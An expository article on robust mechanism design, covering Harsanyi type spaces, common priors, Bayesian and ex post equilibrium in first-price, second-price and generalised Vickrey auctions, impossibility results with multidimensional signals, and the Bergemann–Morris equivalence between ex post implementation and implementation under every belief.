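# Equilibria that hold under every belief: robustness to the prior in mechanisms and auctions

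## Types, beliefs and why auction predictions depend on them

In a game of incomplete information, people must act without knowing something important about what the others want, know or expect. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction. Each bidder for a painting knows what it is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rival, and she must choose her bid based on that guess. To predict the bids, an economist specifies what each bidder believes and looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only her own. Different beliefs usually lead to a different equilibrium, which is a problem because beliefs are hard to observe.

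Economists who study robustness to the prior look for equilibria that hold whatever the players believe, and for rules of play that have such equilibria. They have found some, but the same rules may also have many other equilibria. When a game has only one equilibrium, that may be because it assumes beliefs that nobody can be sure the players hold.

### Types

Until the late 1960s, game theorists had little to say about games with incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to an infinite regress in players' expectations. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The best price for firm 1 depends on what its managers expect firm 2's costs to be. It also depends on what they think firm 2's managers expect firm 1's costs to be, because that expectation will influence firm 2's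 price. These expectations about expectations continue without end, so an analyst who modeled them directly would need probability distributions over probability distributions at every level.

Harsanyi combined everything private about a player into one object, the player's type. A type determines the player's payoffs and the player's beliefs about the other players' types. Since those types also include beliefs, a single probability distribution for each type is enough to generate the whole tower of beliefs about beliefs. Types can also represent uncertainty about things other than tastes, such as which strategies a rival has available. Harsanyi handled this case by treating an unavailable strategy as one with a payoff so low that the rival would never choose it.

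Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, describes a type as a player's "tastes and thoughts". Player i's payoff type, θ_i, is their private information about preferences or values alone. A type is a payoff type together with beliefs. Two people who would each pay up to 0.6 for a painting have the same payoff type, but their types differ if one expects a rich rival and the other a poor one. A type space lists each player's possible types, with the payoff type and beliefs of each.

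A small type space can hold surprisingly elaborate beliefs. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives one with two belief labels for each of two players, which carries over easily to bidders whose values are either low or high:

| Label | What a bidder with this label believes |
|---|---|
| t₁ (bidder 1) | Bidder 2 certainly has a low value and label t₂ |
| t₁′ (bidder 1) | Bidder 2 certainly has label t₂′; the value is low with probability 0.3, high with probability 0.7 |
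| t₂ (bidder 2) | With probability 0.5 bidder 1 has a low value and label t₁′; with probability 0.5 a high value and label t₁ |
| t₂′ (bidder 2) | Bidder 1 certainly has a high value and label t₁′ |

A full type combines one of these labels with the bidder's own value. Bidder 1 with label t₁ is certain that her rival's value is low, and that her rival thinks bidder 1's value is equally likely to be low or high. At the next level, she is certain that her rival gives probability 0.5 to her being someone who thinks the rival's value is high with probability 0.7. The table has only four rows, but one can derive such statements from it at every higher level.

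Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, built a formal model of the infinite hierarchies of beliefs and showed that the result is again a game of Harsanyi's kind. As Siniscalchi explains, what economists call the universal type space contains every hierarchy in which the levels do not contradict one another and in which the players are certain of this about each other, at every level. Harsanyi's formalism therefore rules out almost nothing until a modeller chooses a small type space, which rules out a great deal.

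### The common prior and Bayesian equilibrium

The most familiar restriction is the common prior, one probability distribution over all types from which every player's beliefs derive. Harsanyi pictured a lottery, held before play, that assigns each player a type. The players all know the odds, but each sees only her own type and uses Bayes's rule to update her beliefs about the others. The situation then resembles a card game, where everybody knows the deck but not the other hands, and the standard tools of game theory apply.

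The restriction rules out some beliefs, including those in the table above. Bidder 2 with label t₂ gives probability one half to facing t₁′, but a bidder with label t₁′ is certain of not facing t₂. No single lottery that gave t₂ a positive chance could produce both beliefs. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* distinguishes consistent games, which have a common prior, from inconsistent ones, which have none. Harsanyi showed that the prior in a consistent game is essentially unique, and he recommended the consistent model unless there were special reasons against it. Most applied work has followed this recommendation.

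With types in hand, an equilibrium is easy to define. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what she expects the others to do. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player has a strategy s_i that assigns an action to each of her types, and every type's action is a best response given that type's own beliefs. If π_i(t_−i | t_i) is the probability that type t_i gives to the others having types t_−i, the condition is that for every player i, every type t_i and every alternative action a_i,

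Σ π_i(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(s_i(t_i), s_−i(t_−i), θ) ≥ Σ π_i(t_−i | t_i) · u_i(a_i, s_−i(t_−i), θ),

where both sums run over the others' types and θ is the list of payoff types that goes with them. Beliefs enter as the weights π_i. Change the weights and the inequality may fail.

A dominant strategy must meet a much stricter condition, which is to be at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other players do. Whether a strategy is dominant therefore doesn't depend on the weights, but many games have no dominant strategy.

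### Two auctions

A mechanism is a set of rules that determines which messages each player may send and what outcome follows from each combination of messages. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the item and who pays what. In a direct mechanism, players only report their payoff types. The designer of a mechanism usually has a goal, which economists express as a social choice function, a rule that assigns the designer's desired outcome to each profile of payoff types. For example, the rule might give a painting to whoever values it most.

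In first-price and second-price auctions, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction.

With private values, where each bidder's value depends only on her own payoff type, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction. If the painting is worth 0.6 to a bidder, raising her bid from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 0.6 and 0.7, and then she wins but pays more than the painting is worth to her. Lowering her bid to 0.5 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 0.5 and 0.6, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. This argument doesn't depend on how likely any rival bid is.

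Values are interdependent when a bidder's value depends partly on the other bidders' payoff types. An oil company bidding for drilling rights, for example, would pay to see its rival's geological survey. In a simple version, bidder 1's value is θ₁ + γθ₂ and bidder 2's is θ₂ + γθ₁, where γ is the weight on the other's information. With θ₁ = 0.6, θ₂ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the item is worth 0.8 to bidder 1 and 0.7 to bidder 2, but bidder 1 cannot work out her value from θ₁ alone. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, remarks that dominant strategies make little sense in such settings. Theorists instead use a weaker concept, ex post equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy remains best once all payoff types are known, provided the others follow theirs.

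### The same bidder, two priors

The first-price auction has no dominant strategy, even with private values. A bidder who bids her full value always earns zero profit, so she must shade her bid below her value, and how far she should shade it depends on the competition she expects.

Take two bidders with independent private values between 0 and 1. Both values come from the same distribution F, where F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and both bidders know F. Suppose bidder 2 bids according to some increasing function β. If bidder 1 has value v and bids β(z), as though her value were z, she wins whenever her rival's value is below z. Her expected profit is

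(v − β(z)) · F(z).

In a symmetric equilibrium she must do best by choosing z = v. Setting the derivative with respect to z equal to zero at that point gives

(v − β(v)) · f(v) − β′(v) · F(v) = 0,

where f is the density of F. The terms with β are the derivative of the product β(v)F(v), which must therefore equal v·f(v). Integrating from 0,

β(v) = (1/F(v)) · ∫₀ᵛ x f(x) dx.

Each bidder bids the average value her rival would have, given that the rival's value is lower than hers. This is a best response because, with the solution substituted back in, the slope of expected profit in z is (v − z)·f(z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above v.

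Now put in two priors. If F(v) = v, the uniform distribution, the density is 1, the integral is v²/2, and the bid is v/2. If F(v) = v², so that high values are more common, the density is 2v, the integral is 2v³/3, and the bid is 2v/3. For a bidder whose value is 0.6:

| Prior | First-price bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit | Second-price bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(v) = v | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.60 |
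| F(v) = v² | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.60 |

She values the painting the same in both rows, but under the second prior her rival is stronger on average, so her best response is to shade her bid less. If she still bid 0.30 against a rival who bids two thirds of their value, she would win only when the rival's value was below 0.45. That happens with probability 0.2025, and her expected profit would drop to about 0.061.

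The truthful second-price bid is 0.60 in both rows, but the bidder's average payment when she wins depends on the prior. It is 0.30 under the first prior and 0.40 under the second, the same as she would pay in the first-price auction. The seller's expected revenue is also the same in both formats, at 1/3 under the first prior and 8/15 under the second. This is an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem.

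A bidder's beliefs about her rival's beliefs can also change her bid in a first-price auction. Suppose her value is 0.8 and she thinks her rival's value is uniformly distributed. If she expects the rival to bid half of his value, she bids 0.40. Now suppose she is convinced that the rival believes both values come from F(v) = √v, a distribution weighted toward low values, and that he thinks everyone agrees. By the formula, she expects him to bid a third of his value, and so never more than 1/3. A bid of 1/3 is then certain to win, so she has no reason to bid more. Changing only her belief about the rival's beliefs has lowered her bid from 0.40 to 0.33.

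The difficulty remains even with a common prior, because bidders may have information beyond it. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) recall an earlier model by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder sees her own private value and a noisy signal of her opponent's. In that model, revenue equivalence between the two formats fails, and neither always raises more money than the other.

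### Wilson's criticism

The dependence on beliefs can become extreme when the designer chooses rules to suit particular beliefs. In an example from Carroll, two buyers' values are independent and uniform on [0,1] with probability 1/2; otherwise, the buyers share one value, also uniform on [0,1]. Each buyer knows her own value but not which case has arisen. The seller asks both buyers to report their values and sells the item to the higher reporter at the price she reported. Each buyer must also accept a side bet in which she receives 1 if the reports match and pays 1 if they differ. A truthful buyer makes no profit on the item and breaks even on the bet on average. If she instead reports less than her value, she is sure to lose the bet, and the lower price cannot make up for that loss. The seller therefore collects the winner's full value, which is 7/12 on average.

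Now suppose the buyers think the chance of a shared value is 0.4. The bet costs a truthful buyer 0.2 on average, and lying costs more, so she does not take part. The seller, who expected 7/12, gets nothing. Such schemes are useful as a warning about the model, in which the seller knows the buyers' beliefs exactly and builds the payments around them. Carroll notes that the theorists who developed the schemes never meant them as practical advice.

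The economist Robert Wilson had made the general complaint in 1987, in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Wilson thought it reasonable to treat the rules of trade as common knowledge, since the participants can read them, but a defect to treat one trader's probability assessment of another's preferences or information the same way. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. He made this criticism as a supporter of game theory, which he says in his Nobel lecture (Wilson 2024) he adopted because it allows "precise specification of who knows what when".

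Bergemann and Morris trace this worry back before Wilson to Leonid Hurwicz, a founder of mechanism design, who in 1972 discussed the need for "non-parametric" mechanisms, meaning rules that do not depend on the distribution of what people are willing to pay. Wilson had also taken a similar line earlier, in *Incentive Efficiency of Double Auctions* (1985). In a double auction, many buyers and many sellers submit sealed bids and offers, under rules that do not refer to anyone's probabilities. Wilson showed that, for a specified class of environments, no other trading rule is sure to be preferred by every trader, whatever their preferences.

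Two research programmes can be traced to these remarks. One looks directly for simple rules that contain no distributions. The other keeps the usual framework of types and equilibrium but enlarges the type space, on the principle, which Bergemann and Morris credit to Harsanyi, that assuming less common knowledge amounts to allowing more types. Bergemann and Morris (2005) took the second approach in *Robust Mechanism Design*, hoping to derive the simple rules rather than assume them.

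### Who is ignorant of what

"Unknown beliefs" can refer to the uncertainty of three different people. The first is a player who does not know what her rivals believe. Harsanyi's theory already covers this case, however uncertain she is, because her rivals' types include their beliefs. She assigns probabilities to those types and maximises her expected payoff as usual.

An analyst who predicts or interprets play has a different problem, because she does not know the players' type space. Suppose she observes a bid of 0.30 in a first-price auction. If the bidders hold the uniform prior, the bidder's value is 0.6. If they hold the prior v², it is 0.45. An analyst who cannot tell which prior they hold can at best report a range, and it is a substantial question in itself how wide that range becomes when she allows for all the information bidders might have. Carroll points out that predicting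 play under given rules logically comes before designing new rules, although historically the ideas have flowed just as much the other way.

The designer has to commit to rules before the players arrive, and often leaves them in place for years. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, observe that the independent private values of the worked example have been the benchmark since William Vickrey's work of 1961, but that exact independence would be an extraordinary coincidence in practice. They think a designer does not know which form of correlation is relevant. They also note that people write down and enforce auction rules, whereas a type space is a loose metaphor for a bidder's messy information. Brooks and Du doubt that anyone could play a mechanism as its designer intended if its rules were rich enough to make bidders reveal their beliefs along with their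 values.

A designer may also not know the bidders' values, which is a separate problem from not knowing their beliefs. In the second-price auction with private values, the seller can predict truthful bids without knowing what the bidders believe about each other. To maximize revenue, however, she should also set a reserve price, the lowest price at which she will sell, and the best reserve depends on the actual distribution of values. It is 0.5 for the uniform distribution and about 0.58 when the distribution function is v². A seller who only wants the painting to go to the bidder who values it most doesn't need a reserve, so she doesn't need to know the distribution or the beliefs.

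## Ex post equilibrium: a best response whatever the others' types

In a Bayesian equilibrium, a player can choose the best action given what she knows and still regret it afterwards. For example, suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values a painting at 0.6 and bids 0.30 under the uniform prior. If she learns after the sale that her rival's value was 0.4, and so his bid was 0.20, she will wish she had bid 0.21. In an ex post equilibrium, no player has such a regret, whatever the others' types.

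Formally, strategies form an ex post equilibrium if, for every player i, every profile θ of payoff types and every alternative action a_i,

u_i(s_i(θ_i), s_−i(θ_−i), θ) ≥ u_i(a_i, s_−i(θ_−i), θ).

Unlike the condition for Bayesian equilibrium, this one has no sum and no belief weights, only a separate inequality for each profile.

It follows that an ex post equilibrium strategy is a best response under every belief about the others' payoff types. A player's expected payoff from an action is a weighted average of her payoffs from it at the others' possible type profiles. If her equilibrium action gives her at least as much as a_i at every profile, it also gives her at least as much on average, whatever the weights. Conversely, suppose her strategy is a best response under every belief. Then it is a best response when she is certain that the others have the profile θ_−i. Her expected payoff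 under that belief is her payoff at θ_−i, so the ex post inequality holds there. Applying this to every θ_−i gives the whole definition.

When payoffs are bounded, it makes no difference if we exclude dogmatic beliefs on the grounds that nobody is ever quite certain of a rival's type. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and some other action does better by 0.1 at one type profile, a player who is 95 percent sure of that profile would still switch, because she expects to gain 0.095 there and can lose at most 0.05 elsewhere. The averaging argument also shows that the strategies remain an equilibrium in any type space, however elaborate its beliefs about beliefs, as long as each type acts on her payoff type alone.

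The inequality covers all the types the others might have, but it holds their strategies fixed at s_−i. This is a large assumption, because a player must be sure what each type of rival would do, even though she need not know which type she faces. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, think this presumes considerable coordination, particularly since an auction may have many ex post equilibria. Bergemann and Morris (2007), in *Belief Free Incomplete Information Games*, call ex post equilibrium a "belief free" solution concept, which is right as long as the beliefs in question are about types.

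Ex post equilibrium was defined under other names before it got its present one. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson defined it as "uniform incentive compatibility" in a 1983 article on efficient decision rules. Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, credits the present term to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, who in 1985 studied a monopolist selling to buyers with interdependent demands. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, finds the same condition in a 1979 article by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who called it uniform equilibrium.

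### Truthful reports and dominant strategies

A dominant strategy has to do well against arbitrary actions by the others, so the condition becomes

u_i(s_i(θ_i), a_−i, θ) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_−i, θ)

for every a_−i as well as every θ and a_i. Any profile of dominant strategies is therefore an ex post equilibrium. The converse is false in general, but it does hold for truthful reporting in a direct mechanism with private values.

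The reason is that any lie bidder 2 can tell is also a report an honest bidder 2 might make. If bidder 2 has type 0.4 and reports 0.1, bidder 1 faces the same outcomes and payments as she would against an honest rival of type 0.1. With private values, she does not care which of the two she faces. Since truth is a best reply to the honest report, it is also a best reply to the lie. *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) states the same equivalence for the case in which truth is strictly best.

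Even with private values, other ex post equilibria need not be dominant. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (Rozen and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example in which two bidders compete for goods A and B. Bidder 1 reports zero for B alone, bidder 2 reports zero for A alone, and both are otherwise truthful. Bidder 1 loses nothing as long as bidder 2 follows this strategy, because giving A to bidder 2, who reports no value for it alone, is never better than giving both goods to bidder 1. If bidder 2 bid for A alone, bidder 1 might miss a chance to buy B at a profit.

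### A Vickrey auction for interdependent values

With interdependent values, bidder 1 can no longer treat a rival's lie as an honest report from a rival of a different type. In the earlier example with two bidders and γ = 0.5, the bidders' values are θ₁ + θ₂/2 and θ₂ + θ₁/2. In the generalised Vickrey auction, the bidders report their payoff types, the higher report wins, and the winner pays 1.5 times the lower report. This price is what the item would be worth to the winner if she had the lowest type that still wins. Against a report of 0.4, that type is 0.4, and the item would be worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to her.

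Suppose the types are 0.6 and 0.4 and both bidders report truthfully. Bidder 1 wins an item worth 0.8 to her and pays 0.6. She cannot bring the price down, because it depends only on bidder 2's report, and if she reported less than 0.4 she would lose. The item is worth 0.7 to bidder 2, who would have to report more than 0.6 to win it and would then pay 0.9. Neither regrets telling the truth, and the same is true at any other pair of types. Against a truthful rival, winning earns bidder 1

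θ₁ + θ₂/2 − 1.5·θ₂ = θ₁ − θ₂.

This is positive when her type is the higher one, which is also when a truthful report wins.

As an example of the averaging argument, suppose bidder 1 has type 0.6 and thinks her truthful rival has type 0.2 with probability q and type 0.9 otherwise.

| Bidder 1's report | Profit if the rival's type is 0.2 | Profit if it is 0.9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the truth) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4q |
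| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4q − 0.3(1 − q) |

She may want to know q to guess how much she will earn, but she doesn't need it to decide what to report.

All this depends on bidder 2 reporting truthfully. Suppose bidder 2, still of type 0.4, reports 0.1, and bidder 1 has type 0.05. The item is worth 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 to bidder 1, but if she reports truthfully she loses and earns nothing. If she reports 0.2 she wins, pays 0.15 and makes 0.10, so truth is not a dominant strategy. Truthful reporting can also make bidder 1 overpay when bidder 2 exaggerates. If bidder 2 reports 0.5 and bidder 1 truthfully reports 0.52, bidder 1 pays 0.75 for an item worth 0.72 to her. In both cases bidder 2's report sets the price, but bidder 2's actual type still affects the item's value to bidder 1.

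No other payment rule makes truth-telling dominant if the item must go to the bidder who values it most. Suppose one did, and let bidder 2 report 0.4. Bidder 1 must want to win with any type above 0.4 and to lose with any type below it, so the price of winning must equal the item's value to a bidder 1 whose type is exactly 0.4. That value is 0.6 if bidder 2's report is honest, 0.4 if bidder 2's true type is 0, and 0.9 if it is 1, and a single price cannot equal all three. Chung and Ely state that efficient mechanisms with dominant strategies do not exist in general once values are interdependent.

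Ex post and dominant-strategy equilibrium also differ outside auctions. Bergemann and Morris study a group deciding how much of a public good to provide, where each member's benefit depends on the others' types with weight γ. They find payments that make truth-telling an ex post equilibrium for every γ ≥ 0, but it is dominant only when γ = 0. Truth-telling is dominant under some less demanding rules, and Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, characterise the social choice functions for which it is optimal whatever the other players' types and strategies.

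### First-price auctions and single crossing

The first-price auction has no ex post equilibrium, even with private values. Suppose bids are not randomised and a coin toss settles ties. Whenever one bid is higher than the other, the winner could have won with a slightly lower bid. In an ex post equilibrium, the two bids would therefore have to be equal at every pair of values, which is possible only if both bidders always bid the same fixed amount. But then a bidder whose value is above that amount would gain by bidding slightly more to avoid the coin toss, and a bidder whose value is below it would gain by bidding less to avoid winning. Any equilibrium of a first-price auction therefore depends on the prior.

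The generalised Vickrey auction needs a single-crossing condition. In Chung and Ely's version, when the other bidders' types are held fixed, the difference v_i − v_j must cross zero at most once as θ_i rises, and from below. Bidder i may therefore come to value the item more than bidder j does as her type rises, and if so, she still does at all higher types. In the two-bidder example, the difference between the values is (1 − γ)(θ₁ − θ₂), so the condition holds whenever γ is less than 1.

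Now suppose γ = 2, so that each oil company's survey affects its rival's value twice as much as its own. With θ₂ fixed at 0.4, the item is worth 1.1 to bidder 1 and 1.0 to bidder 2 when θ₁ = 0.3, and 1.4 and 1.6 when θ₁ = 0.6. An efficient rule must therefore give bidder 1 the item when her type is 0.3 but not when it is 0.6. Her payment can depend on whether she wins but not otherwise on her report, because she would choose the cheapest report that led to the same outcome. So she faces one price for the item. The lower type is willing to win only if that price is at most 1.1, and the higher type is willing to lose only if it is at least 1.4. No price meets both conditions, so no efficient ex post equilibrium exists.

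Without single crossing, a seller could still make truthful reporting an ex post equilibrium by always giving the item to bidder 1 for free, since reports would have no effect. But efficiency can no longer be guaranteed. When bidders' information has several dimensions, much more than efficiency can fail.

### Information with more than one dimension

A single number often doesn't capture what a bidder knows. An oil company may have one estimate of how much oil is in the ground and another of its own drilling costs, and its rivals care only about the first. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that when signals are multidimensional, efficient rules generally cannot be implemented even in Bayesian equilibrium. This left open whether useful but inefficient rules could have an ex post equilibrium.

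In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) study a model with two agents and two alternatives. They show that, for generic values, an ex post equilibrium can deliver only constant social choice functions, which choose the same alternative whatever anybody reports. Each agent has a continuous signal with at least two dimensions and a value that depends on the other agent's signal. Money can change hands, utility is linear in money and differentiable, and the rule must be deterministic.

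Hashimoto extends the theorem to utility functions that need not be linear in money or differentiable. "Generic" here means that the theorem holds for a residual set of these functions, so the exceptions are contained in a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The integers, for example, are nowhere dense in the real line.

*Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues 2006), by the same four economists, discusses an example that shows the obstacle. A seller must give an item to one of two bidders. Each bidder i has two signals, p_i and c_i, both between 0 and 1, and values the item at p_i + c_i·c_j, where j is the other bidder. As before, each bidder faces a price that depends only on the other's report. At signals where bidder 1 is just indifferent between winning and losing, bidder 2 must be too, because the seller always sells.

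If c₁ rises by a small amount δ and p₁ falls by c₂·δ, bidder 1's value does not change, so she is still indifferent between winning and losing, and bidder 2 must be too. But bidder 2's value has risen by c₂·δ, so bidder 2's price must rise by the same amount. That price depends only on bidder 1's signals, yet it must rise by the right amount for a whole range of values of c₂. If the price changes smoothly, this is possible only when it does not depend on c₁ and falls one for one as p₁ rises. An increase in p₁ alone would then make both bidders want to win, bidder 1 because her value rises and bidder 2 because the price falls, but only one of them can have the item. Jehiel and colleagues show that allowing prices to jump does not solve this problem.

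If the signals are independent and uniform, the second-price auction has a sensible Bayesian equilibrium in this example. It is not an ex post equilibrium, because two rivals who make the same bid may have very different signals. A rival whose bid reflects a high c makes the item more valuable to bidder 1 than one whose bid reflects a high p, so she may wish she had bid more after losing to the first. If the bidders see only each other's bids after the sale, they have no such regret.

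Bikhchandani noticed that the theorem relies on at least two agents caring about the choice between any two outcomes. This condition fails for ordinary private goods when the seller may keep the item, because a buyer who doesn't get it doesn't care whether her rival gets it or nobody does. In the same example, suppose the seller offers the item to buyer i at the price p_j + c_j and sells if buyer i's value is higher. At most one buyer can qualify, and truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium. With signals (0.9, 0.5) for buyer 1 and (0.4, 0.4) for buyer 2, buyer 1 pays 0.8 for an item worth 1.1 to her.

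This loses the seller some sales. If buyer 1's signals are instead (0.5, 0.5), the item is worth 0.7 to her and 0.6 to buyer 2, but their prices are 0.8 and 1.0, so the seller keeps it. With lower prices of p_j + c_j², buyer 1 would buy it at 0.56, and truthful reporting would still be an ex post equilibrium. But these lower prices can send the item to the wrong buyer. With signals (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8), buyer 1 values it at 0.66 and buyer 2 at 0.56, but buyer 1's price is 1.04 and buyer 2's is 0.54, so buyer 2 gets it.

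Bikhchandani proves that such mechanisms exist for any number of buyers if a multidimensional form of single crossing holds, and extends the construction to several objects when a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts. He concedes that the impossibility would return if buyers cared even slightly about who else gets the item, but argues that approximately ex post mechanisms would survive. This defence seems reasonable for most auctions. It helps less with public decisions, where the outcome is the same for everyone, although Bergemann and Morris point to special cases that avoid the impossibility there too, such as when all agents want the same thing.

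These results depend a good deal on monetary transfers. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) considers two people choosing between a safe option worth 0 to both and a risky one worth θ_i + βθ_j to person i, with types between −1 and 1. Each person's information is one-dimensional, yet for any β strictly between 0 and 1, only constant deterministic rules are ex post incentive compatible.

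Suppose β = 0.5 and θ₁ = −0.2. Person 2 prefers the risky option whether θ₂ is 0.3 or 0.6, but person 1 prefers it only when θ₂ is 0.6. If a rule chose "safe" when person 2 reported 0.3 and "risky" when person 2 reported 0.6, person 2 would report 0.6 even with type 0.3, so the rule must choose the same option for both reports. Similar reasoning links all the cases, so the rule must choose the same option in all of them. Even letting person 1 decide does not work, because with type −0.2 she may choose "safe" and then change her mind on learning that θ₂ is 0.6.

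### Approximate stability in large games

Exact ex post equilibrium is a demanding condition. But Kalai (2004) showed in *Large Robust Games* that in many games with a large number of players, ordinary equilibria come close to meeting it without any special design.

In Kalai's example from the 2002 draft of *Large Robust Games*, players choose between two computers, I and M. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others. She gets 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of other players whose choice she matches. Everyone choosing their favourite is a Bayesian equilibrium. With two players it is far from ex post stable, because half the time they choose differently, and each gets 0.1 when switching would have given her 0.9.

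With more players, she regrets her choice only if more than 5/9 of the others chose the other computer. The chance of that is about 14 percent with 100 opponents and about 0.02 percent with 1,000.

Kalai calls an equilibrium (ε, ρ) ex post Nash if, once the players have seen everyone's types and actions, the probability that anyone could gain more than ε by revising her own action is at most ρ. He proves that for any given ε there are constants A and B, with B < 1, such that every equilibrium of every game in the family with at least m players is (ε, A·Bᵐ) ex post Nash, so the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. These equilibria also remain approximate equilibria when the rules change, for example to let players move one after another, see some of the earlier choices, talk, or revise their actions.

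The family is broad, but types must be statistically independent, and the possible types and actions must come from fixed finite lists. A player's payoff may depend on the others only through the proportions of them with each type and action, and it must vary continuously with those proportions, uniformly across the family.

Kalai shows what can go wrong without continuity. Suppose one player is an expert who picks the computer she prefers, and everybody else wants only to match her. It is an equilibrium for the others to choose at random, but each of them then has a one-half chance of regret, however many players there are. Continuity fails because everyone's payoff depends on the expert's choice, even when she is a vanishing fraction of the population.

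Even with many players, these equilibria still depend on the prior. The law of large numbers lets a player predict the mix of types approximately, but only if she knows the right probabilities. If each player had a 70 percent chance of preferring I and everyone knew it, a player who liked M would expect 0.37 from choosing M and 0.63 from choosing I, so it would not be an equilibrium for everyone to choose their favourite. Kalai acknowledges that known priors are a strong assumption.

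## When ex post equilibrium is the same as equilibrium under every belief

An ex post equilibrium, in which each strategy stays best once all payoff types are known, is an equilibrium in every type space. A designer who cares only about outcomes could make a weaker, case-by-case demand, that each type space have an equilibrium that gives an acceptable outcome at every combination of types in it. Players with the same payoff type but different beliefs could then behave differently, and the designer could even use different rules for each type space.

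Like ex post equilibrium, the case-by-case demand involves only partial implementation. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) defines this as requiring at least one solution of the game to give an acceptable outcome. Any rule with an ex post equilibrium meets the case-by-case demand. Bergemann and Morris proved in 2005 that the converse also holds whenever the designer wants a social choice function, with exactly one right outcome for each profile of payoff types, even though a designer who can adapt to beliefs has much more to work with.

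### Why the demands coincide

Suppose a social choice function f meets the case-by-case demand. By the revelation principle, we can assume that players report their types truthfully, since a mechanism can carry out their equilibrium strategies for them. Pick a player i and a profile θ_−i of payoff types for the others. Consider the type space in which each of the others has only one possible type, whose payoff type is given by θ_−i, while player i may have any payoff type. Everybody knows the others' payoff types, so only player i has anything to reveal.

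If player i has payoff type θ_i and reports θ_i′, the outcome is f(θ_i′, θ_−i), because f allows no other. Truth is therefore a best response only if

u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ) ≥ u_i(f(θ_i′, θ_−i), θ).

This is the ex post inequality for player i when the others have payoff types θ_−i. Repeating the argument for every player and every θ_−i gives all the ex post inequalities. Each type space gives only a few of them, but they all concern the same function f, so together they show that truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium.

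In most auctions, the designer cares who gets the item but leaves the payments open, so several outcomes are acceptable at each profile. The theorem still applies if the environment is separable, meaning that an outcome consists of a common part, which may matter to everyone, and a private part for each player, which can matter only to that player. At each profile, the designer must want one particular common part but may accept many private parts, as long as what she accepts for one player does not depend on what another receives. In an auction without restrictions on payments, the common part is the allocation of the item and the private parts are the payments.

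The proof barely changes. The type space for player i and θ_−i now yields a payment for player i at each of her reports. These payments, taken over all players and profiles, form a complete payment rule. They are always compatible because no condition links one player's payment to another's.

The earlier auction with γ = 2 has no efficient ex post equilibrium, and efficiency fails even on a simple type space. Suppose everyone knows that bidder 2's type is 0.4, while bidder 1's type is either 0.3 or 0.6. Efficiency requires bidder 1 to win with the lower type and lose with the higher one, but no single price makes both types willing to do so. Even rules designed for these particular beliefs cannot make the auction efficient.

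Bergemann and Morris also have equivalence results for type spaces with a common prior that gives every payoff profile positive probability. Such type spaces may concern a designer more than ones in which everybody knows the others' values. A supplement to their paper extends these results beyond utility that is linear in money.

### Ledyard's result for private values

John Ledyard had reached the private-value version much earlier, in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978). Economists had already shown that people could gain by misrepresenting their preferences under almost any attractive group decision rule. Most of these results concerned dominant strategies, which left some hope for Bayesian equilibrium, where honesty has to be the best choice only on average. Ledyard's theorem limits that hope, because it shows that a choice function that is implementable whatever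 the agents believe about each other's preferences is also implementable in dominant strategies, as Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012) state it in *Locally robust implementation and its limits*.

With private values, this follows from the argument above, because a truthful ex post equilibrium of a direct mechanism is then also a dominant-strategy equilibrium. When the candidate with the most votes wins, honest voting may be optimal under some beliefs, but it is not optimal under all of them. Suppose three people vote for A, B or C, and C wins any tie. A voter ranks A first, B second and C last, and is sure that one of the others will vote for B and the other for C. If she votes for A, the three-way tie elects C, so she does better to vote for B, who then wins.

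By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when voters choose among at least three alternatives and their preferences are unrestricted, only dictatorial choice functions are implementable in dominant strategies. By Ledyard's result, only these are therefore implementable under all beliefs.

### When several outcomes are acceptable

The equivalence can fail if the designer accepts more than one common outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben run a business together and may open a shop in the north or the south of their town. Only Ann knows whether she is keen to run a shop, and only Ben knows where the customers are. They have agreed to open a shop if and only if Ann is keen, and either site is acceptable. They will not pay each other or choose at random. Ben lives in the north and would like the shop there wherever the customers are.

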